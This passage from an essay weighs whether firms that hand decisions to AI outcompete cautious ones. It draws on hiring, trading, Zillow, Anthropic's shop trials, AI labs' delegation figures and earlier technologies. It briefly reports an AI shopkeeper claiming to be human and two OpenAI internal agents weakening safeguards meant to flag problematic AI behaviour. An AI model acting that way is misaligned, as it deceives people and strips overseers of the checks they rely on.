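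Older evidence also suggests that displacement builds up slowly. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) studied American public companies between 1997 and 2019, before generative AI. It measured each company's exposure by how closely other firms' patents matched the technologies the company relied on. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had about 11 per cent lower profit growth over one year and 29 per cent lower over five. They also lost market share, and the losses grew with time. Because these companies were still trading, a count of closures would have missed most of the effect.

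Official statistics add a further delay. When Gallacher wrote in April 2026, the Census Bureau had not published its counts of businesses actually formed for any year after 2022. The absence of a wave of closures is therefore only weak evidence against selection. It is stronger evidence that firms without AI were not already failing quickly, because a sudden wave would show up sooner in bank records and unemployment claims.

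### Investors as a selecting force

Investors could favour AI-reliant firms before customers do. If investors expect AI to make a company more profitable, its share price may rise. The company can then raise more money by selling the same number of new shares, and can use its shares to buy competitors. It may therefore grow at other companies' expense before AI has changed its work.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how share prices responded to ChatGPT. They used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks would take at most half as long with the help of such systems, then estimated how much of each American public company's work consisted of those tasks. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed companies' shares returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than those of the least exposed. By the end of March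 2023, the cumulative gap had grown to more than 9 per cent. A similar difference appeared between companies in the same industry, which makes the study more relevant to competition than PwC's comparison of insurers with mines.

The measure describes the work a company's staff did, not whether the company used AI. Hardly any company could have used ChatGPT to raise its profits within two weeks. Share prices in those weeks reflected a forecast that exposed companies would benefit and keep some of the gain, although their rivals could use the same chatbot. Babina's (2026) review of this research, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, treats investors' perceptions and firms' actual activity as separate things to measure, which can lead to different conclusions.

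Investors did not expect every exposed company to benefit. In property sales and leasing, the more exposed companies did worse than the less exposed ones. Finance companies as a group lost value, although the more exposed among them did better than the rest. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that in some industries new competitors might use AI to displace existing firms. A company may save money by having AI do some of its work, but a newcomer could also use AI to offer the same work at a lower price.

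Later sales data do not clearly support the optimism. Rice and Guerrini found no detectable sales advantage for adopters after ChatGPT's release, although they studied companies that said they used AI rather than those whose work was exposed to it. Any money investors had moved towards AI-reliant firms by 2025, when the data ended, had not yet led to a detectable shift in sales.

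## Studies of firms that let software make decisions

According to the competitive argument, firms that let AI act without a person's approval should have an advantage. But most firms in the studies so far used AI to help with work that people still controlled, as did two-thirds of adopters in the Census survey. There is much less research on delegation itself, and the best of it concerns older software such as hiring tests, trading programs and pricing systems. These cases can still show when firms benefit from handing over a decision, and whether those that keep a person in charge lose business.

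### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had begun to test job applicants online. A statistical formula, not a language model, rated each applicant green, yellow or red according to how well people with similar answers had done in the job. Managers saw the ratings but made the hiring decisions themselves, and could choose a yellow applicant over a green one.

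The firms introduced the test at different times in 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those still waiting for it. According to an early version of *Discretion in Hiring*, workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. If managers had mostly overruled it because they noticed something useful in an interview, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often made exceptions out of bias or error.

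*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that test scores were better than managers' discretion at identifying workers who would stay. This is good evidence that human review can make a decision worse. But the study compares managers who overruled the test often with managers who did so less, and all of them could still overrule it. A firm that banned exceptions would also lose the few good ones, such as rejecting a highly rated applicant who was rude at the interview.

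The study also does not show whether better hiring won any customers. Suppose a call centre has 100 seats, workers stay 100 days on average and each new worker costs $1,000 to train. If workers stay 15 per cent longer, the centre needs about 317 new workers a year instead of 365 and saves $48,000, or 1.6 per cent of a $3 million payroll. The centre gets this saving simply by using the test, which rivals can also buy.

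### Share trading without human dealers

Delegation had much larger effects in share trading. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Until the 2000s, people called specialists did this on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Automated firms then took over most of the work. Their programs mainly followed rules that people had written, often combined with statistical forecasts of the next price movement, and did not use language models.

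The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how quickly trading moved away from the New York Stock Exchange. In January 2005 the exchange took about 10 seconds to carry out a small order and handled 79 per cent of trading in the shares it listed. By October 2009 it took 0.7 seconds, but its share of trading had fallen to 25 per cent as orders went to electronic rivals. LaBranche, once one of the largest specialist firms, sold its floor business to Barclays in 2010 for $25 million. Barclays sold its floor business to GTS, a high-speed trading firm, in 2016.

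Speed mattered far more here than in most businesses. If a market maker offers to sell a share at $20.01 and news raises its value to $20.10, a faster trader can buy before the quote changes, and the market maker loses 9 cents a share. To recover the loss on each share, it would have to buy and sell nine others at a one-cent spread. If a person had to approve every new quote, the market maker would always be too slow to prevent such losses.

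Trading programs are also easy to measure, by the money they make. They trade thousands of times a day, so a firm can discover within hours whether a new rule works. Customers switch instantly, because one Microsoft share is the same as another and brokers use computers to find the best price. A very small advantage can therefore win a trading firm a lot of business, whereas an insurer that answers letters slightly faster may gain hardly any.

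Rivals copied each other, but being fastest remained profitable. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the typical profit from each gap hardly changed. The first firm to trade on a gap took the profit, so every firm had to keep buying faster equipment.

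This is the best evidence that firms can lose a market because people, rather than software, make their decisions. It comes closer than any other case to passing all five tests for selection. But regulation also contributed. Under American rules adopted in 2005, other trading venues had to respect a quoted price only if computers could trade on it automatically, so human dealers lost a legal protection while also facing faster competitors.

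### Higher profits at German petrol stations

Firms can also profit from delegation without taking business from anyone. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2023 article with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, describe the software as AI-driven. It uses machine learning to set prices and is not a language model.

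Nobody published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly changed how they set prices, for instance by responding to rivals much faster. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was changing, so the researchers used adoption by the brand's head office as an instrument for the station's own adoption.

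In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose at stations that adopted pricing software if they had competitors nearby, but not if they had none. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software and rose 28 per cent when both did. If the software had raised margins by helping a station beat a slower rival, the gain should have been largest while the rival was still setting prices by hand.

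For example, suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, making €400. If one cuts its price by a cent and the other takes a day to notice, the first might sell 7,000 litres at a margin of 7 cents and make €490. If the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells about 5,000 litres and makes only €350. Neither station then has a reason to cut prices. If margins instead rise by 28 per cent and drivers buy as much as before, each station makes €512.

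Each station still has half the market, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero. Drivers pay the extra €112. Clark and Ershov say the software may have softened competition. Softer competition also makes it easier for a badly run station to survive. Delegation could still spread this way, because each owner has a reason to adopt the software once the other has. But an owner who refused would not lose customers to the station with software, and would keep prices lower for everyone.

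### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital had prospered from automated trading. It carried out orders for large brokers, and AP reports that it oversaw trading in 524 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order system nearly destroyed the company. The system was a fixed program that used no machine learning.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight had been installing new code on eight servers. A technician missed one, leaving old code on it, and no second technician checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, the system received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of its own, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

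Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. The SEC found that nobody acted on them, although Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it with $400 million, and the following year it merged with Getco, another automated trading firm.

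The market punished Knight, but its business went to a firm that delegated just as much to software and had not made the same mistake, rather than back to human dealers. Knight lacked a check on changes to its software. Such a check would not have slowed any trade. A $200 check that was certain to find the missing code would have been worth making even if such a mistake happened only once in 2.3 million updates.

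### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell. A machine-learning model, not a language model, estimated what each house would sell for. Managers decided how many houses to buy and staff could influence offers, so Zillow delegated less to software than Knight did.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow lost about $304 million on its house-buying business that quarter because it had paid more for houses than it expected to sell them for. Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, according to Fortune (2021). ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds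 that the business would have needed too much capital.

The forecasting task was hard. *Price Prediction Turns Perilous* explains that the model had to predict prices three to six months ahead, to within a few thousand dollars, and that it had learned from data that predated the pandemic's property boom. Zillow also could not learn quickly from its mistakes. A trading firm knows within seconds whether it paid too much for a share, but by the time Zillow had resold a house and found that it had overpaid, it might have bought thousands more.

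A company that relies on a model to set its offers can also lose money when sellers have better information. Suppose the model values houses worth $300,000 at $280,000 half the time and $320,000 the other half, and the company offers those amounts. The estimates are right on average, but owners who know what their houses are worth refuse the low offers and accept the high ones, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. A check by a local estate agent could be worth far more than it costs in such a market.

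Zillow's failure shows that delegating decisions to software can lose money in a market with little room for error. Very few companies bought houses on this scale without an algorithm, so the case does not show that human-run firms beat automated ones at the same business. Opendoor, a rival that also priced houses by algorithm, stayed in the market after Zillow left. Zillow survived because the programme had served only a small share of its customers.

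### A shop run by Claude

Language models are the first software that can attempt most of the decisions involved in running a business, whereas hiring tests and trading programs each make one narrow kind. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

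The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Staff persuaded it to give discounts and to sell tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A shopkeeper would have caught most of these errors immediately, so having a person approve each sale would probably have made the shop more profitable.

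Later versions did much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, in which the shop expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable but was still open to manipulation and legal mistakes. The model was once ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until a staff member pointed out that American law bans onion futures trading.

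Better models were only one reason for the improvement. Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, and narrowed what it could do by requiring it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It cut the number of discounts by about 80 per cent but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

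The trial has little bearing on competition because Anthropic did not run a similar shop with a human manager for comparison, and a shop inside an office has few rivals. Many customers also worked for the company that built the model and enjoyed trying to fool it. Ordinary customers would try less hard to fool it, but a real business also has to deal with fraudsters, who try harder. The models are now more than a year old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

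Anthropic tested delegation more fully in a newer trial, *Project Deal*. Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them over the messaging service Slack. Once the trial began, the agents could not ask the employees to approve a price or a sale. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. The trial shows that agents can complete real sales without approval. It does not show whether people do worse by insisting on approval, because none of the agents had to ask first.

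### How much AI laboratories delegate

Companies that build AI are among those that rely on it most. At OpenAI, the median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, which would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If extensive delegation to AI were already profitable anywhere, these companies should be among the first to profit from it, because their staff know the systems well and computers can test much of their work automatically.

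OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often its coding agents, which use language models, finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Type of task | Period | Share completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| The same | October 2026 | 46% |
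| Would take a person four to eight hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| The same | October 2026 | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | August to October 2026 | 25% |

The figures cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if researchers had begun to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they had learned to pick suitable tasks. Even so, completion rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, which suggests that agents are coming to need less human help with this kind of work.

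People still make the larger decisions. OpenAI said in September that its staff set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system, according to Fortune (2026). Planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

An agent can finish a task without help and still have its work reviewed. A researcher may leave it alone for three hours, then read everything it has done before using the results. OpenAI has had reason to be careful, since EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company might not notice the harm from an error like that until much later.

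Google describes a similar division of work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person may still have reviewed the other 12 per cent. AI could therefore write most of Google's code while people kept control of nearly all of it.

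The laboratories' reports conflict on whether this AI use makes them faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. In an interview seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 model came out, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both could be true if AI sped up some steps while others limited overall progress. Later models may also have benefited more from AI's help than Argon did.

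The effect may be larger at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's investigation of the company and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. If she is right, a laboratory that refused to use AI in its research would soon fall far behind.

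That would be strong support for the view that AI-reliant firms win, at least in this industry, but much weaker support for the claim about oversight. The leading laboratories all use AI heavily, so the relevant comparison is between those that review its work closely and those that don't. They do not publish figures that would allow this comparison; OpenAI counts tasks, while Google counts code changes. A laboratory with a better model will also be able to delegate more to it, so success could cause delegation as easily as the reverse. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu said people would keep oversight of the process.

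### When it pays to remove the human check

A simple calculation helps to explain why delegation paid in some of these cases and failed in others. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those that a human reviewer corrects, and *L* the cost of each error that gets through. Reviewers also overrule some good decisions. Let *f* be how often they do that, *M* what it costs, and *k* the cost of the review itself, including any delay. The value of reviewing one decision is then

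*edL* − (1 − *e*)*fM* − *k*

A firm gains by dropping the review if the result is negative. The figures in this table are invented, but they resemble those in the decisions described above.

| Decision | Errors corrected (*edL*) | Good decisions overruled | Cost of review (*k*) | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 refund | 2% × 80% × $40 = $0.64 | $0 | $1.50 | −$0.86 |
| Choosing between two applicants | 30% × 40% × $2,000 = $240 | 70% × 25% × $2,000 = $350 | $50 | −$160 |
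| Buying a house | 20% × 50% × $20,000 = $2,000 | 80% × 5% × $10,000 = $400 | $500 | $1,100 |

Refunds are too small to be worth checking, which may be why Klarna could leave routine requests to a chatbot and keep people for complex ones. In hiring, the managers are the problem, because they spoil good choices more often than they correct bad ones. One bad house purchase costs the same as 40 reviews. For a market maker, *k* is so large that the other terms hardly matter, because a quote that waits for approval is useless.

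A firm can do this calculation only if it knows the software's error rate, so quick feedback matters as much as accuracy. A model that made few errors in testing could also make many more once other people learn how it behaves and can gain from its errors. House sellers accept the offers that are too high, and Claudius's customers kept asking until they got a discount.

Better AI would reduce *e*, and for most everyday decisions that would eventually make human review a waste of money, as Hendrycks expects. It would have less effect on decisions where one error can ruin the company. If a fault that costs $460 million occurs once in a million decisions, a review that always catches it is still worth $460 per decision. Firms might then use a second AI system as the reviewer, which would be cheaper than a person but might make the same mistakes as the first.

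Share trading is the only case in this section in which firms clearly lost business because people handled each decision. The hiring study also suggests an advantage for software, but it measured only the quality of the hires. No study of language models has yet compared competing firms that differ mainly in whether a person approves what the AI does. Companies could produce such evidence fairly easily. For instance, they could let AI agents approve refunds up to $200 in half of their branches and up to $50 in the rest, then compare costs, complaints and repeat sales.

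Even in share trading, people kept some control. They stopped approving individual trades but still set limits on how much a program could buy or lose. American rules require every firm with direct market access to have such limits, so a careful firm does not bear the cost alone. The limits work as fast as the program does, so the competition that made human dealers too slow has given firms much less reason to remove the limits.

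## How earlier technologies spread among competing firms

The New York Stock Exchange lost most of its trading to faster electronic rivals in under five years, but few industries change that quickly. Defenders of the competitive argument rely on the ideas that firms slow to adopt a better technology are soon driven out, and that small early gains are a poor guide to how large the gains will eventually be. Earlier technologies offer a way to check both ideas.

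### Hand-loom weavers in Britain

Hendrycks's comparison of AI with the power loom suggests a swift defeat for anyone who keeps to the old method. In British cotton weaving the change took about half a century. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, reproduce the standard estimates of how many people worked in the industry:

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Workers in cotton factories |
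|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

British factories had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, yet the number of hand-loom weavers rose until 1820 and stayed at its peak for another decade. One reason is that power looms were hardly faster than hand looms in the first decade of the century. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast, and a boy minding two of them could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. The market was also growing. Britain's imports of raw cotton increased more than tenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s, so factories could expand for years before hand-loom weavers had to leave the trade.

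Weavers also stayed in business by accepting less money. Their average weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and just over 6 in 1830. A family near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and only 12 in 1833. In 1814 about a tenth of that went on loom repairs, rent and similar costs, and the rest was the family's own pay, so the family could keep weaving at prices that would have bankrupted a business with wages to pay. Some weavers disliked factory discipline, but many had little other work available because no other industry nearby was hiring on a large scale.

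The power loom probably did not cause most of the early fall in hand-loom weavers' pay. In 1820 there was only one power loom for every 17 hand-loom weavers. Hand-loom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and tens of thousands of newcomers had crowded into it.

The number of hand-loom weavers also understates how much business had moved to factories. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. If each was seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, they could do the work of 750,000 hand looms, while only 213,000 hand-loom weavers remained. Factories may therefore have had more than three-quarters of the country's weaving capacity, even though there were still twice as many hand-loom weavers as in 1788.

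The power loom is a case of selection against people who kept the old method. Many of them were close to being small businesses, since contemporaries described them as selling cloth rather than labour. But the case doesn't support Hendrycks's stronger claim that firms lose by using human labour at any stage, because the winning firms still employed people to tend their better machines. The cotton factories employed 452,000 people in 1862, including spinners, far more than the number of hand-loom weavers at its peak. In the United States, the power loom had almost completely replaced the hand loom by 1860, according to *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914*. Twenty years later, an American weaver typically minded about six power looms, and could not tend many more because the looms needed frequent attention.

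### Electric motors in factories

Electric motors took decades to change American factories, and their early benefits were small. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shafts could reach them, even if materials had to travel back and forth. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a few large motors but kept the layout, shafts and belts, so they saved some power but gained little else. The blog post *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* points out that adding motors to a working steam plant also raised its capital costs, which could make the factory look less productive for a while.

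The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then occupy a single storey, with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and workers could repair one machine without stopping the others. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of that acceleration.

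Owners could have good reason to wait, because tearing down an old factory that still worked was expensive. Factories designed around electric motors therefore spread first in industries that were expanding and needed new plants anyway, such as tobacco and electrical machinery. An economist who compared industries in 1910 would have found electric motors where growth was fastest, partly because growth had led firms to adopt them.

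Factories could evidently keep an inferior technology for decades without closing. The gains from electricity were small at first and large later, but this doesn't show that small gains usually grow. Economic historians study electricity because it turned out to matter, and they have less reason to write about technologies whose gains stayed small.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the light bulb and the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once nearly everyone had it, output per hour stayed at the higher level, but growth returned to its earlier rate. The dynamo raised growth for longer because it made many other improvements possible. The small gains firms have reported from AI are compatible with either pattern. If AI is more like the light bulb,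 it can give some firms an advantage over others only until they all have it.

### Minimills and American steel

The best measurement of how markets select firms by their technology comes from the American steel industry. An integrated mill makes iron from ore in a blast furnace and then turns it into steel. A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace and is typically about a tenth the size. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2015) covers American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. Plants could not switch between the two technologies, so the owner of an integrated mill could adopt the newer one only by building or buying a minimill.

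Over those four decades the industry's productivity rose by 22 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), gives figures that divide the growth as follows:

| Source of growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Business moved from integrated mills to minimills | 23% |
| Minimills became more productive | 28% |
| Among integrated mills, business moved to better plants and weaker ones closed | 30% |
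| Individual integrated mills became more productive | 19% |

The first share is higher in the published abstract, at a third. Using the lower figure, a little over half of the growth still came from business moving between plants.

Integrated steel mills had caught up with minimills in average productivity by 2002. Some integrated mills improved, but most of the catching up happened because the weakest closed or lost business. Minimills at first could not make sheet steel. They made mainly simple products such as bars, and they drove out the integrated mills that made the same things. An integrated mill that specialised entirely in sheet steel in 1963 was about 31 percentage points more likely to survive until 2002 than one that specialised entirely in bars.

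Minimills were only about 7.5 per cent more productive than integrated mills, and productivity varied much more than that from plant to plant. Yet their share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24 per cent in 1977 to 81 per cent in 2002, which means that their sales of it grew about 11 per cent a year faster than those of other producers. A modest advantage can therefore matter even when the gaps between surviving firms are wide. Minimills also earned a higher return on capital, which made them attractive to build.

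The early cotton factories had grown by meeting new demand, but minimills had to take business from other steelmakers because American steel output fell from about 130 million tons in 1960 to 110 million in 2000. Competition then passed much of the minimills' gain to customers. In 1963 the average minimill charged about 1.8 times what it cost to make an extra ton of steel, and by 2002 it charged only 1.1 times that cost.

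Collard-Wexler and De Loecker could measure all this because the records were unusually good. The Census Bureau surveyed every steel mill every five years and covered more than 90 per cent of output in the years between, so the records include plants that later closed. Each plant also listed its products and materials, which showed whether it was a minimill and let the researchers adjust for the price of what it made. Without that adjustment, the minimills' advantage would have appeared to be only 3.8 per cent, because they tended to sell cheaper kinds of steel. It also helped that the industry sold nearly the same products in 2002 as in 1963.

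Minimills were still 8.4 per cent more productive than other plants owned by the same company in the same year, so better company management does not explain the difference. Imports could account for at most a third of the steel industry's productivity growth.

Researchers have no such records of what firms delegate to AI. It can also take a firm only an afternoon to change how much it delegates, whereas a blast furnace remains in use for decades.

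### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of technology to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates three steps that forecasts often merge: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms decide to use the products. The last step, diffusion, is usually the longest. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes diffusion as the changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms that make full use possible.

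Each step can only happen so fast, and some steps depend on each other. In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. Developers could improve the cars only by learning from their use, but the cars had to be fairly good before they could be widely used. He expects AI in general to rely more on this kind of learning, because developers have largely exhausted what it can learn from the internet.

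Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will stay in control, and that a growing part of human work will be controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. The weaver minding six looms is a precedent for such work, but only as long as the machine needs minding. Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome but don't give it a probability.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, making stronger claims about AI itself. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They criticise both those who ignore this delay and those who merely point it out, and want to find out how trials could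 become faster.

They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their early tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If that gap persists, it matters for delegation, because many of a company's most important decisions are open-ended. A firm may learn only years later whether it chose the right supplier or entered the right market.

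This position is persuasive about the economy as a whole but less informative about competition, because an economy can change slowly on average while a few firms change fast and take business from the rest.

### The case that AI will spread faster

Generative AI has spread among individuals faster than personal computers did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using it less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent three years after IBM launched its first model. However, Bick and his colleagues found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the computer.

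People also used AI for little of their working time. Narayanan's slides give a range of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, and an increase in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The productivity range matches the hours range if AI makes those hours 25 per cent more productive. These are early figures, and use has grown since.

The comparison with computers also favours AI, because a personal computer in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars, while anyone who already owned a computer could try ChatGPT for free. For firms, though, the low cost is part of the case for expecting AI to spread quickly, because it removes one large cause of delay. A manufacturer that wanted the full benefit of electricity needed new motors and often a new building, whereas an accountancy firm can start using AI with a subscription and the computers it has. The firm still has to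 reorganise its work, however, and most American adopters told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing about their business in order to use AI.

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what is counted. About a quarter of American firms had adopted AI by November 2026 in the sense that a steam-powered factory with electric lamps in its office had adopted electricity. David's figures for motors measured the share of factory power that was electric. The nearest equivalent in the Census data is the share of firms that have handed many tasks to AI, which is one or two in a thousand. By that measure, AI adoption is still near its beginning, as the adoption of motors was in the 1890s.

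Defenders of rapid change can also point out that AI keeps improving while firms adjust to it. The power loom did too, but AI is improving much faster. Unlike an electric motor, it might also do some of the reorganising itself, by rewriting procedures or moving records to a new system. Rapid improvement makes long delays more costly, but it also gives firms a reason to wait. A company that rebuilt its customer service around the chatbots of 2024 may have to rebuild it again for agents, while a rival that did nothing can buy the agents straight away. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and it probably differs between industries.

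### Slow spread and eventual selection

Even if change is as slow as Kapoor and colleagues say, AI-reliant firms could still end up with most of the business. There were more hand-loom weavers in 1820 than ever before, but forty years later they had almost disappeared. Slow change is therefore consistent with the claim that markets favour AI-reliant firms, though not with versions in which cautious firms fail within a few years.

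Selection can even matter more when a technology spreads slowly, because a firm that rivals copy at once has no time to take their customers. Suppose that AI-reliant firms do 20 per cent of the business in a market and grow 5 percentage points a year faster than the others. Selection, through this faster growth, adds about 0.8 points to their share in the first year. If firms with 5 per cent of the remaining business also switch to AI that year, imitation adds 4 points, and selection accounts for only a sixth of the total change. If firms with just 0.5 per cent switch, imitation adds 0.4 points, and selection accounts for two-thirds.

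The ease of buying AI therefore speeds up adoption but weakens selection. Selection is stronger when reorganising a company is difficult and some companies manage it sooner than others. Delays that affect every firm equally do not strengthen selection. If all drug companies must wait for the same clinical trials, a company with better AI gains little from being ready early.

Slow adoption also gives people time to change its course, though they need the power to do so. Hand-loom weavers petitioned Parliament for help, but fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832. Today, people who want to preserve human oversight have more ways to make it a legal requirement.

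If defenders of the competitive argument can explain decades of weak results by saying that change is slow, then present evidence can hardly count against their claim. A fairer test is to look for change in narrow markets, where it appeared early in the steel industry. Minimills raised their share of hot-rolled bar from 24 to 40 per cent between 1977 and 1982, while integrated mills still made most of the country's sheet steel. Selection took decades to work through the whole industry, but it was visible in the sales of one product within five years. If AI-reliant firms are displacing cautious ones, they should be gaining share in some narrow markets long before most of the cautious firms close, as they may already be doing in stock images.
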